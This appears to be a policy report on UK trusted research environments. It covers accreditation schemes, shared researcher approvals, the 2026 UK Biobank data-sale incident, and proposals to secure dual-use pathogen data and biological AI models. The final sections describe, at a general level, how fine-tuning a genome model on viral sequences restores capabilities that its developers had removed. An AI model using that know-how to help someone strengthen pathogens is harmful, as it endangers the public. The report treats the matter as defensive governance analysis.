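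The main argument for changing this is that a self-assessment is hard for others to rely on when deciding whether to provide money or data. Two operators can give themselves the same score based on very different evidence, or without publishing any. DARE UK recommends SATRE 2.0 to funders and policymakers who want assurance that the infrastructure they pay for meets a recognised specification, but an operator's own assessment gives them only weak assurance of that.

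SATRE also covers more of what a TRE does than any of the three rulebooks the Scottish safe haven compared it with. A single accreditation against SATRE could let an operator present its evidence once, and would include things a security certificate leaves out, such as output checking and public oversight. It could also allow the shortcut that the engineers proposed in 2022. Dundee and the Alan Turing Institute have both published code that other institutions can use to deploy their TREs, so an accreditor could examine each design once and then check only how each new operator had configured and staffed it.

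SATRE was not written for auditors. It requires operators to prevent unauthorised data movement "to a reasonable extent" and to be "reasonably convinced" of a user's identity. This wording suits a guide for many different kinds of TRE, but an auditor would need to know what counts as reasonable. The UK Statistics Authority had to write long guidance on evidence and grades before it could assess its 29 capability controls, and SATRE has several times as many statements.

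Formal accreditation might also make operators less honest. The Scottish safe haven could publish its 13 scores of zero because nothing depended on them. If an operator could lose access to data because of a low score, its staff would have a reason to round scores up and to press for the harder statements to stay optional. They would have influence over this because the community that operates TREs also writes the specification. This works for a shared guide that anyone can improve, but it would be a conflict of interest if the specification became an accreditation standard.

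A new scheme would also add to the burden unless data owners dropped an existing one, and neither DARE UK nor the interest group can make them do that. The most important data owners, in the health service and central government, are already working on their own accreditation.

On balance, the case is weak both for a separate SATRE accreditation and for leaving every score unchecked. More promisingly, bodies that already accredit operators could organise their evidence by SATRE's statements and verify the ones that overlap with their own controls. In the Scottish mapping, 71 of the 79 mandatory statements had at least a partial match in one of the three existing rulebooks, so assessors already look at something relevant to most of them. The accrediting bodies would need to agree which matches are close enough to count, and publish which statements they had verified and which the operator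 had only self-reported.

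## One researcher approval for many environments

Researchers have much the same problem as operators, because those who pass one TRE's checks often have to prove the same things to the next. In December 2023, TRE staff discussed whether a national service could check researchers for all TREs. The UK TRE Community's notes of that session, *Researcher Passports* (2023), give a rare estimate of the work involved.

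UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, had six full-time staff handling researcher approvals. The staff collected each applicant's CV, publications and contact details, then asked the applicant's institution to confirm the connection. About 30,000 people had applied since the project began, and each application took between 10 minutes and an hour. That adds up to between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, or very roughly three to 18 years of work for one person. These checks established only that applicants were who they said they were, since UK Biobank did not assess their skills.

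### The Research Accreditation Service

ONS launched its Research Accreditation Service in April 2020, with funding from ADR UK. ADR UK's *ONS launches new Research Accreditation Service* (2020) described it as a single service for becoming an accredited researcher and using data held by ONS or any other processor accredited under the Digital Economy Act.

An outside company ran the Research Accreditation Service until its contract ended in spring 2025. ONS then split the work between two systems of its own, as it explained in *Introducing the replacement to the Research Accreditation Service (RAS)*. The People & Projects Service accredits researchers, whichever TRE they plan to use. A separate system handles project applications to the Secure Research Service.

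Provisional accreditation lasts three years rather than the usual five. To renew, a researcher must pass the Safe Researcher Training test again. ONS also accepts training and tests from other providers if the researcher sends evidence, but it still checks the person's qualifications or experience itself.

Eight of the 13 accredited processors give researchers access to data. All eight rely on this status for work under the Act, but each project still needs its own accreditation.

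Some bodies have adopted the status more widely. Since 30 October 2025, Research Data Scotland has required it from everyone who applies through its Researcher Access Service, according to *Accredited researcher status introduced for Researcher Access Service applications* (2025). Applicants must also belong to an approved UK organisation. A company's researcher can get ONS accreditation on the same terms as an academic, but in Scotland they would have to work with an approved institution or have public staff run the analysis.

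Other operators use part of the ONS process and repeat the rest. One operator at the 2023 workshop required ONS training but also contacted the applicant's institution. Our Future Health and the NHS's regional environments have their own registration processes.

### A common data access agreement

Even after approving a researcher, an operator usually needs a contract. Brophy, Bellavia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a standardised cross-sectoral data access agreement template for research*, compared the agreements of nine established UK TREs. They found enough in common to write one set of principles, and removed clauses left over from when researchers received copies of the data, such as a promise to destroy those copies.

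The resulting *Trusted Research Environment Data Access Agreement Template* (2023) fixes the main clauses and leaves local details to annexes.

| Heading | Fixed for everyone | Set by each operator |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employer answers for its researchers and reports leavers within five working days | Training standard; penalties |
| Projects | Use only for the approved purpose; operator publishes the project and its researchers | How to extend or amend a project |
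| Settings | Logins stay confidential; operator monitors use | Device security; method of monitoring |
| Data | No attempt to identify or contact anyone; employer reports incidents within 12 hours | Datasets; permitted linkage; extra terms for NHS data |
| Outputs | Only approved outputs leave, with no personal data in them | Output checking; acknowledgements |

The agreement binds the employer. Researchers do not sign it, but they must accept terms of use on screen before they enter the TRE. If a researcher breaks those terms, the employer has broken the agreement.

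One member of the public who reviewed the principles doubted that an institution could oversee 100 researchers in a single TRE, and another thought a researcher could sign faster than a university's administrators. Brophy and colleagues reply that legal action against an individual is very rare, and that contract staff will get quicker as the wording becomes familiar. They point to the standard agreements for clinical trials, which junior staff can review because nobody usually changes them. That comparison is reasonable only if operators don't use the annexes to restore their old clauses. The annexes also contain the terms on liability, which lawyers are likely to care about most.

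A common contract does not make one TRE's approval valid at another. An employer whose researcher needs three TREs must still sign three agreements, though the second and third should take less time to read. If an operator suspects a breach, the main clauses require it to immediately suspend access for one or more researchers and investigate, but do not require it to warn other operators.

### Passports and registers

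The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that writes standards for sharing genetic data, has designed a digital credential for researchers called a passport. Each passport is a collection of "visas", each recording one fact about the holder. According to CINECA's *Implementation of the GA4GH researcher ID specifications in the ELIXIR AAI*, these facts can include the person's role, employer and permission to use particular data. One visa might confirm that the holder is a genuine researcher, which is enough for some datasets. Another might record that a committee has approved the holder's request to use a more sensitive dataset.

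An operator whose system receives a passport has to decide whether to trust both the organisation that vouched for the fact in each visa and the one that issued the visa. If the visas belong to different accounts, GA4GH also requires the system to check that a trusted source has linked those accounts to the same person. The standard gives operators a common format, but each operator still decides which organisations to trust.

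Each visa has an expiry time. A system can verify a visa's digital signature without contacting the issuer, so it might continue to accept a visa after the issuer has withdrawn it. Issuers can reduce this risk by making visas short-lived and renewing them often.

The NHS has taken a simpler approach with a central register. Since 1 April 2026, anyone who wants data from England's regional secure data environments has had to register with the NHS Research SDE Network, which connects these environments. The network's *Policy on user and organisation registration* allows a person to register once and then apply to any of them.

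The employer registers first and signs an agreement with the network. It then confirms each researcher's identity, job and recent data protection training, states that it knows of no reason to refuse them access, and accepts liability for their conduct. Employers must also declare whether they develop weapons or do anything else that might conflict with NHS values.

These checks are quite different from those of ONS. The NHS criteria require neither a degree nor a test, but they establish where someone works now and who will take responsibility for them. So even if the two schemes recognised each other, each would need something from the other before it could drop its own check.

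The network says that registration is not accreditation or endorsement. Stewart explains in *Keeping research data safe* that the network originally called the process "validation", but members of the public thought "registration" better described a single step that gives no access by itself. Registration does not cover NHS England's national environment, which requires its own data sharing agreement and service agreement. Approval to use the Health Data Research Gateway, a catalogue of datasets, does not count towards registration.

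Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), one of the bodies behind DARE UK, is building a researcher register for TREs of every kind. The original UKRI grant, *Standardising and Deploying Sensitive Data Research Passports*, was for a UK-wide service based on international passport standards. The project is now the Safe People Registry, a web platform developed with the SAIL Databank and a group led by Felix Ritchie, who helped write the main papers on the Five Safes. Researchers and their employers create profiles with the information that TRE operators need, and each operator then makes its own decision.

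These schemes differ mainly in whether operators share a decision or only the evidence for one. Sharing only the evidence saves less work but lets a cautious operator refuse a researcher. People at the 2023 workshop disagreed about which they needed. Some wanted an independent body to accredit the passports, while others asked whether a full history of a researcher's activity would be enough for each TRE to decide.

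| Scheme | Who makes the claim | Who relies on it | When it expires | How a withdrawal reaches others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS accreditation | UK Statistics Authority, after checks by ONS | Accredited processors; Research Data Scotland | Five years, or three if provisional | Authority may tell processors; it also updates a public list |
| NHS network registration | Employer and network | Regional NHS environments | Five years, with yearly confirmation by the employer | Network tells the environments, which then act themselves |
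| GA4GH passport | Employer, data committee or other trusted body | Any system that trusts that body | Time set in each visa | Visa expires, or the system checks with the issuer |

### One researcher and three environments

Suppose a university researcher wants to study how income affects people with diabetes. She needs earnings data from the ONS Secure Research Service, hospital records from a regional NHS environment and genetic data from Our Future Health. Her university has registered with the NHS network, but she is new to all three environments.

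| Environment | Forms | Training | Decisions about her | Decisions about her project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS Secure Research Service | Account request; accreditation; project application | Safe Researcher Training and test | Accreditation | Ethics assessment; data owner's agreement; project accreditation |
| Regional NHS environment | Registration; employer's vouching form; data access request | Employer's data protection course, within the past year | Employer's endorsement; network registration | Data access committee |
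| Our Future Health | Registration; study application | Not counted | Registration | Access Board |

That makes at least eight forms, two training courses and nine decisions. There may be more, because an environment can require further training or checks, and several data owners may need to agree. One of the forms, in the NHS Research SDE Network's *Apply to access data*, has at least 43 questions.

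If all three environments accepted her ONS accreditation as sufficient, she could skip both registrations, and her employer would not have to vouch for her. Five forms and six decisions would remain, most of them about the project. Shared researcher approval can't remove those, because a trustworthy researcher may still propose a study that a data owner doesn't want.

### Mistakes and bans

One objection to sharing approvals is that one issuer's mistake affects every environment. If ONS accredited someone with a forged degree, eight processors would treat that person as qualified. When each environment does its own checks, a later check may catch what the first missed.

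The protection this gives depends on what the later environments check. If they all review the same CV and email the same department, a forgery that gets past one will probably get past the others. A second check adds more protection if it uses different evidence. For example, the first could test the researcher's competence and the second could use an employer's payroll records.

But a shared system can also apply a ban across environments. At the 2023 workshop, someone asked how to block a researcher who had damaged another TRE, and the notes record no answer. The Digital Economy Act scheme partly solves this problem. Processors must report breaches to the UK Statistics Authority, which can withdraw a researcher's accredited status. All eight access providers rely on that status, but a researcher who lost it could still apply to UK Biobank.

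Bans are likely to spread more slowly than approvals, though. A researcher who wants access will show an operator proof of approval, but has no reason to mention its withdrawal. The UK Statistics Authority publishes its list of accredited researchers as a spreadsheet correct as of a stated date, so an operator that relied on the list alone could miss a recent withdrawal. People at the workshop complained that official records did not reflect changes.

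The NHS network asks employers once a year to confirm their researchers' details. If an employer ignores a reminder, the registration lapses after six weeks. Employers and researchers are supposed to report job changes sooner, but if neither does, someone who leaves just after the yearly check could stay registered for more than a year. After the network withdraws a registration, each environment still has to close the person's account under its own procedures.

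A mistaken ban would spread too, and could shut an innocent researcher out of every environment at once. An operator could reasonably suspend access after a warning from elsewhere, but before making the ban permanent it should know who issued the warning, on what evidence, and whether the researcher can appeal. The NHS policy lets organisations appeal if they fail to register, but the procedure for handling concerns about registered users had not been written when the network approved the policy in March 2026.

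### Adoption and time saved

The ONS scheme is by far the most widely used of these approvals, with more than 6,400 accredited researchers by July 2026. But it covers only a minority of environments: eight accredited processors give researchers access, while 48 organisations identified themselves as TREs in DARE UK's *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025*.

Much less information is available about the newer schemes. The Safe People Registry was in a "soft launch" in February 2026 and still looking for TREs to try it, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Checking the paperwork* (2026). The NHS network tested its register with a few users before making it compulsory, but has not said how many people have registered or how long registration takes.

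HDR UK's *Annual Outcome & Impact Assessment* (2025) reports more than 1,000 views and more than 800 downloads of the common agreement. These figures show interest, but not how many operators have signed contracts based on the agreement. HDR UK planned to compare the time from project approval to data access before and after TREs adopted the agreement, which would be a good test, but its assessment reports no results. The Pan UK Data Governance Steering Group maintains the agreement and in June 2026 added a three-party version for operators appointed by an NHS board.

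No scheme has published measurements of the time saved, and the saving for researchers may be modest. Research Data Scotland says ONS accreditation takes three to five weeks, while the median project application to the Secure Research Service takes 50 working days. Researchers can often seek personal approval while preparing the project, so removing a second personal check might not get them the data any sooner. Operators such as UK Biobank, whose staff check thousands of people by hand, would probably benefit more.

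## The 2026 sale listings of UK Biobank data and the guidance that followed

UK Biobank vets researchers itself and does not rely on ONS accreditation. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank traced the data to hospitals and projects it had approved.

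### The listings

Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, according to the Oversight Committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. The records contained health data but no names, addresses or NHS numbers.

| Approved institution | What the seller offered | Who took the data, by the institution's account |
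|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Data on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project, using a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant identifiers | No explanation so far |
| Tongji Hospital | Data including some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project, using a registered researcher's account |

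The second case is the least clear. The lead researcher at Chao-Yang got details of the dataset from the seller, and UK Biobank matched the dataset to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. But the identifiers in the seller's screenshot came from the Chao-Yang project. UK Biobank banned all four hospitals in the table, though it may reconsider its bans on the two in the second case once it finishes investigating.

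UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through these listings. But a contractor working for it obtained an extract of the Tongji data, so at least one seller could supply data. UK Biobank could do little to check what the hospitals told it, and it still does not know what motivated the sellers.

### What UK Biobank had checked

The technology minister, Ian Murray, told MPs that there had been no cyberattack and that accredited organisations had downloaded the data, according to Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba*. "Accredited" here can only mean approved by UK Biobank, which is not one of the 13 processors accredited under the Digital Economy Act.

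UK Biobank's own approval process requires an institution to have a track record of legitimate health research and to be in a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's affiliation and background and run the name through sanctions-screening software. Researchers must take training, including a course on confidentiality, before they use the platform. The institution signs a contract forbidding it to share or sell the data, and confirms every year that everyone with access has registered.

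The two people the hospitals identified had not registered, so UK Biobank had never vetted them, and stricter background checks on registered researchers would not have covered them. It is unclear whether the account holders knew what was happening. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor authentication, which makes it harder to use an account without the colleague's knowledge but does little if the colleague helps.

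The Oversight Committee's report mentions no ISO 27001 or other security certificate for the platform. The platform runs on DNAnexus software and Amazon Web Services servers, according to DNAnexus' *Innovative cloud-based research analysis platform launched to increase scale and accessibility* (2021). A certificate held by either supplier would not cover UK Biobank's decisions about what researchers could download.

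The platform also lacked NHS accreditation as a secure data environment. UK Biobank had planned to obtain certification from the Department of Health and the NHS after building a system to check outputs, and expected to be ready for assessment by the end of 2027. A month before the listings came to light, medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

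### How the data left the platform

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download de-identified data to their own computers. It opened the platform to all researchers in 2021, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to download, but researchers could still download other data. In mid-2024 it moved nearly all new work onto the platform and marked every file it supplied there as non-downloadable.

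Researchers could still download files they had created, since they needed their results for publication. Nobody checked those files before they were downloaded. UK Biobank believes that the people involved modified tables of participants' records and exported them as if they were results. The software allowed such exports even though the training and contract prohibited them.

UK Biobank lists the review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs" in its account of its Five Safes controls. That review can catch a revealing table in a paper, but by then the researcher has taken the underlying files off the platform. The platform's supplier also looks for unusual downloads, but only after they have happened. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip-off.

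### What an accreditation audit could have caught

An auditor using SATRE or the UK Statistics Authority's capability controls would have quickly found the missing output check, because both require a process for checking outputs. The Authority's rules would have allowed it to refuse accreditation for that failure alone. An ISO 27001 auditor might have missed the problem, because that standard lets operators choose their own controls.

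But UK Biobank, NHS England and the government already knew that the platform lacked output checks. In 2025 they agreed not to put GP records onto it until it had them, but left the existing health records available without that protection. An accreditor could have refused accreditation or set a deadline with a penalty attached, which might have mattered more than another finding that the checks were missing.

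An auditor sampling expired projects could also have found weak record-keeping, since about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted downloaded data after their contracts ended. Staff opened an incident within an hour of the email, but the full board did not hear about it for a week. A rehearsal of the incident procedure might have revealed that delay.

An audit would have been much less useful against a borrowed login. An auditor can test the login system and look for odd patterns of use, but can't predict which researcher will let a colleague use their account. ONS reduces this risk by approving the places where people work and refusing all access from abroad. UK Biobank could not refuse access from abroad without abandoning a founding commitment, because its participants agreed that researchers around the world could use their data.

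Auditing the platform would not have secured the copies that researchers had already downloaded. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded data between 2012 and mid-2024, and about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026. Some researchers have accidentally published participants' records along with their analysis code. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, counts hundreds of public leaks in the past year. He also cites the Guardian's demonstration that two facts about a participant can be enough to find their record.

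UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which a researcher or other third party has identified a participant without that person's active cooperation, and that the participant in the Guardian's example cooperated. Both statements can be true, and the cooperation made the demonstration ethical, but someone who already knew the same two facts about a neighbour might be able to identify the neighbour without help.

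### The nine recommendations

The Oversight Committee consisted of three UK Biobank trustees and two outside members of its information governance committee, advised by the risk expert. Its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives interviewed. This was therefore largely an internal inquiry, although it criticised the organisation openly. It recommended that UK Biobank:

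1. bring serious incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours
2. obtain contact details for all participants and be able to write to all of them on the same day
3. commission an external security review of its systems and data management
4. review the whole process for giving researchers access, including tougher sanctions
5. create a security team to look for misuse and exposed data
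6. have old downloads deleted as far as possible, and audit the deletions according to risk
7. prevent downloads of participants' records, first with manual checks and then with automated ones, and meet the government's requirements for secure data environments
8. commission research with other data holders on the risk of re-identification, including by new AI models
9. review how much risk the board is willing to accept

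UK Biobank accepted all nine recommendations. Only the seventh would bring the platform closer to outside accreditation. Under it, UK Biobank is to meet the requirements, but there is no set date for an assessor to confirm that it has.

According to the report, a repeat of the incident "should no longer be possible" once output checks are in place. That prediction is too confident. Checks should make it much harder to remove half a million records at once, but a checker could miss records disguised as results. A user could also photograph a few records on the screen without exporting anything.

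### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request. It stopped analyses in progress and told 28,582 researchers by email to expect access again in early May. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, later announced in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would instead reopen in phases from September, and extended every project by six months.

Under his plan, researchers could at first work on the platform but not download anything. Manual checking would begin later in 2026 with limited capacity, because checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Automated checking would follow by early 2027, although according to the timetable in the Oversight Committee's report, the decision-making software will not be ready until between April and June.

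UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions for access. Outside experts must give assurance that the platform is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each project and institution must be up to date with training, annual reports and deletion of old data. The last condition gives institutions that still want access a strong reason to complete overdue deletions.

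Researchers were still asking for news in mid-September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news article of 13 November. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data controllers. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as "reopening" in stages, so some access may have resumed or may resume soon.

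The security firm's finding removes one obstacle to reopening, but it is not NHS accreditation.

### The July 2026 guidance on genomic data

On the day the platform closed, the UK government told the Commons that it would soon issue guidance on controlling data from research studies, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). On 2 July it published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which covers how holders of such data should decide on access and how approved users should work with it.

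The guidance covers data holders that receive UK government funding. UK Biobank is a charity, but it appears to be included because the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research help to fund it. A company that holds genetic data but receives no public money would apparently not be covered. The guidance sets out what the government "expects", which is weaker than a statutory duty. Its force in practice will probably depend on funders and on the bodies that supply health records.

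The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes the main safeguards as secure data environments, controls on international access and protective security based on the Five Safes. UK Biobank's old practice of sending out copies of its data would be hard to reconcile with secure data environments.

For cyber and personnel security, the guidance refers holders to existing requirements, so how much protection this adds will depend on which of them a holder has been neglecting. Holders that already meet the requirements may have little to change, but those that have never had an outside assessment could have a lot of work to do.

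The guidance also covers what holders should consider when someone applies from another country or territory, which implies that they should judge each application rather than issue a blanket refusal. UK Biobank already screened for sanctions and had discussed certain categories of applicant with the government's research collaboration advisers and the National Protective Security Authority. A ban on Chinese institutions would have excluded the hospitals in this case, but also many researchers who had followed the rules, and it would have left the export route open to everyone else.

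The government announced no new accreditation with the guidance, so an operator that wants to prove it complies will have to use existing or planned schemes. For a platform with linked health records, the obvious candidate is the planned accreditation for NHS secure data environments. Until that accreditation is running, funders and data controllers will have to judge for themselves whether an environment is good enough.

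The Health Research Authority welcomed the guidance as timely. Its interim director of approvals, Jonathan Fennelly-Barnwell, stressed that secure environments and output controls are only part of research governance, and that a study's sponsor should keep oversight of how researchers access data. In its response, the Authority promised to make expectations clear and proportionate, but proposed no penalty for operators that ignore them.

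### Consequences for operators

Institutions lost access over the incident, and the Information Commissioner's Office began a criminal inquiry into whether a third party had broken data protection law. The regulator has separately asked UK Biobank questions about the breach, but the criminal inquiry does not concern UK Biobank's own conduct.

UK Biobank still lost money, and its reputation and staff morale suffered. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The closure was the heaviest sanction, but much of the harm fell on researchers, who reported that it threatened thesis deadlines and funding milestones. The government also had to improvise the closure, because the platform had no accreditation to suspend. An accreditation scheme could have set out in advance what would trigger a suspension and what the operator would have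 to fix.

In June, medConfidential (2026) complained that the Oversight Committee's report did not show how much data had leaked, and asserted, "It has all leaked." The report discusses old downloads and data accidentally published with code, but it gives no total for the leaks, so participants cannot use it to judge how far their data have spread.

medConfidential's sharpest criticism of lax enforcement concerns a different case, an AI model trained on patients' records in NHS England's secure environment. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group objects that HDR UK "faces no consequences" over the model. It alleges that the project was on hold for breaking the rules and that the team had never asked for any outputs to be checked, so it asks what evidence supported the team's public claims of success. It also wants the project's other data controllers to face scrutiny,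 including the pauses in data supply that normally follow a breach of contract with the NHS.

HDR UK does not appear to have replied publicly to these allegations. Its separate comment on UK Biobank, *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, argues that good practice already exists but that there is no system-wide oversight to make sure everyone follows it. Such oversight would answer medConfidential only if the overseer could stop an operator from receiving or using data. NHS data controllers already have some of this power, and UK Biobank cannot fully reopen without their approval. Before the listings, they used it to withhold GP records but let the rest of the platform keep running without output checks.

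## Proposals for secure environments for hazardous biological data and models

In February 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposed trusted research environments for data that do not identify patients, but from which an AI model could learn how a virus spreads between people or escapes their immunity. Anyone who obtained such data could train a model to help design a more dangerous pathogen, and nobody could recall the data afterwards.

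### Why biosecurity researchers turned to data

Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, trace the proposal to the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that the more than 100 researchers who backed data controls at the anniversary meeting had endorsed the framework itself, but the people who proposed the framework claim only that the researchers backed data controls in general. It isn't clear how many of them would support these particular levels and controls.

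Most earlier work on AI safeguards dealt with models rather than data. A developer could leave hazardous data out of training, protect the finished model from theft or train it to refuse dangerous requests. All of these depend on the developer's judgement. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the framework, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data. Even a good guess may not be enough, because if the developer releases the model openly and the missing data are on the web, somebody else can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset).

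The evidence for this comes mainly from ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works on genomes. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model was then poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Researchers who helped write the framework later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting held-out viral sequences and which SARS-CoV-2 variants escape immunity.

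So training data seem to shape what a biological model can do, and a user with the right data can undo a developer's precaution. But these experiments measured prediction, not how much the restored ability would help someone make a working virus. The fine-tuning also used existing sequences, whereas the proposal covers only newly created data.

The framework was inspired by the handling of private records, where controlling data at the source is common practice. It also argues that controlling the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would benefit open science, because developers would have less reason to worry about releasing models openly. In the same month, Bloomfield and colleagues published a companion article in *Science* on governing biological data.

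### Five levels of pathogen data

The proposal assigns each kind of data to a Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Access control | Examples of technical security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs; limits on download volume; alerts for unusual use |
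| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Identity accreditation | Hardware login keys; watermarks that help to trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Use approval | A trusted research environment; decoy records that reveal intruders |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with traits enhanced beyond those found in nature | Pre-screening | A trusted research environment; facial recognition; records of where data came from |

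The names resemble the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated, so a laboratory at biosafety level 2 does not necessarily produce BDL-2 data.

The paper names the four access controls without defining them. Presumably, managed access means registration and basic checks, identity accreditation means confirming who the user is, and use approval means a decision about a particular piece of work. It is less clear what pre-screening adds, since it could apply to the person, the project or both. Anyone building an accreditation scheme on these tiers would first have to decide which.

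Several of the technical measures are also immature. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide data even from the system's administrators, but few academic researchers have that hardware, and according to the proposal, masking data throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible". Watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits a sequence. Recognising users by how they type takes months of recording for each person. The two highest levels are therefore closer to a research programme than to a specification an operator could build to now.

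The BDL framework assumes that the most dangerous abilities come from functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to what it does. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalise well enough from large collections of sequences, the lightly controlled data in BDL-1 might be enough to produce abilities that the controls on BDL-3 and BDL-4 are supposed to prevent. The paper acknowledges that the framework would then need revision, and it describes the levels as hypotheses to test.

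They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because rapid sharing can save lives. This exception seems necessary, but someone would have to decide very quickly when it applied, and data released under it would stay public after the outbreak ended.

### Requirements for the environments

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets four requirements for an environment that holds biological data for training AI, organised under the Five Safes.

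1. The operator classifies data by biological hazard and stores only what each project needs. Where possible, it holds summaries derived from sequences instead of the raw sequences.
2. Researchers work on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection and controlled software installation. If they train a model on highly hazardous data, they cannot export its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work.
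3. The operator verifies users' identities and signs agreements that limit researchers and their institutions to public-interest projects. It may also require training in biosecurity.
4. Checkers examine outputs for biosecurity risks as well as privacy risks, and block dangerous sequences, laboratory protocols or advice on making a pathogen more effective.

The second requirement goes further than British practice on models, because SATRE lets each operator set its own export policy. The third requires little that is new, and the paper cites the common data access agreement that Brophy and colleagues developed for British TREs.

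The fourth is the hardest. A checker can look for privacy risks by counting how many people a table cell covers, but checking a new protein requires judging what it might do in a living body. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that current tools cannot do this reliably. An enclave could avoid part of the problem by releasing only aggregate results, as the proposal allows, but that would be of little use to a team trying to design a vaccine protein and take it to the laboratory.

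The proposal cites OpenSAFELY and the SAIL Databank in the UK, a US collection of COVID-19 records, and the commercial platform DNAnexus as evidence that TREs work at scale. It acknowledges that none of them is a precedent for large AI training runs. DNAnexus is also an awkward example because its software runs the UK Biobank platform, which had no output checks. This strengthens the case for the fourth requirement, but it also shows that using a well-known platform does not guarantee that the requirement is met.

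A secure environment for training AI would also need far more computing power than most TREs have. The proposal suggests special computing clusters or partnerships with the largest cloud companies.

### A board, deadlines and appeals

The proposal's institutional side draws on complaints about how the United States has overseen research. Policies on dual-use research, which could be used for good or harm, have relied on scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a vague test that people apply differently. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has often overseen research that it also funded. Its committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and researchers have found refusals hard to appeal. Many of the rules apply only to scientists who receive government money.

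Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write and regularly revise rules specifying which virus families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level. The rules would apply to companies as well as grant-holders.

A laboratory planning an experiment would go through these steps:

1. The lead scientist classifies the expected data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
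2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The Board, or a group of its members, reviews the more worrying types of experiment itself.
4. A scientist who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

Scientists would have guaranteed response times for access requests too, though the paper doesn't propose a number of days. Congress would also fund a public or private body to build a compliant research environment, so small laboratories would not each need their own. User fees could help pay its running costs. If Congress is slow to act, NIH or its equivalents abroad could write the first version of the rules.

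The design only partly solves the problems it is meant to address. The definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all rely on whether data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, a phrase the proposal criticises in earlier policy. The Board would be expected to replace it with objective definitions, which may be the hardest part of its work. Most reviews would also begin with institutional committees, although the proposal calls complete self-regulation inappropriate. Deadlines and appeals protect scientists from a committee that is too strict, but the only check on a lenient one is the Board's own review of selected experiments.

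In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, written for EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium, Judd (2026) argues that American biological data are too fragmented to combine easily, which holds back science and weakens national security. He therefore proposes managed access to data on people, crops and livestock as well as pathogens. Controls that make more data usable could win support from researchers who would oppose controls designed only to keep people out.

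### Tiers of access to biological AI models

Controls on data do little about a model that somebody has already trained. Carter and Butchello (2026) address this problem in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. They interviewed developers and funders in six case studies of managed access, then interviewed 15 more people and discussed a draft at an online workshop in September 2025. The framework therefore reflects informed opinion about what would be workable. Carter and Butchello have not tested whether its checks would stop a malicious user.

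A developer can release a model in full, with its code, training data and weights, or keep it on a server and let people use it through an application programming interface (API). Someone with the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. With an API, the host can watch how people use the model, block suspicious requests and withdraw access. Carter and Butchello therefore apply looser criteria to API users.

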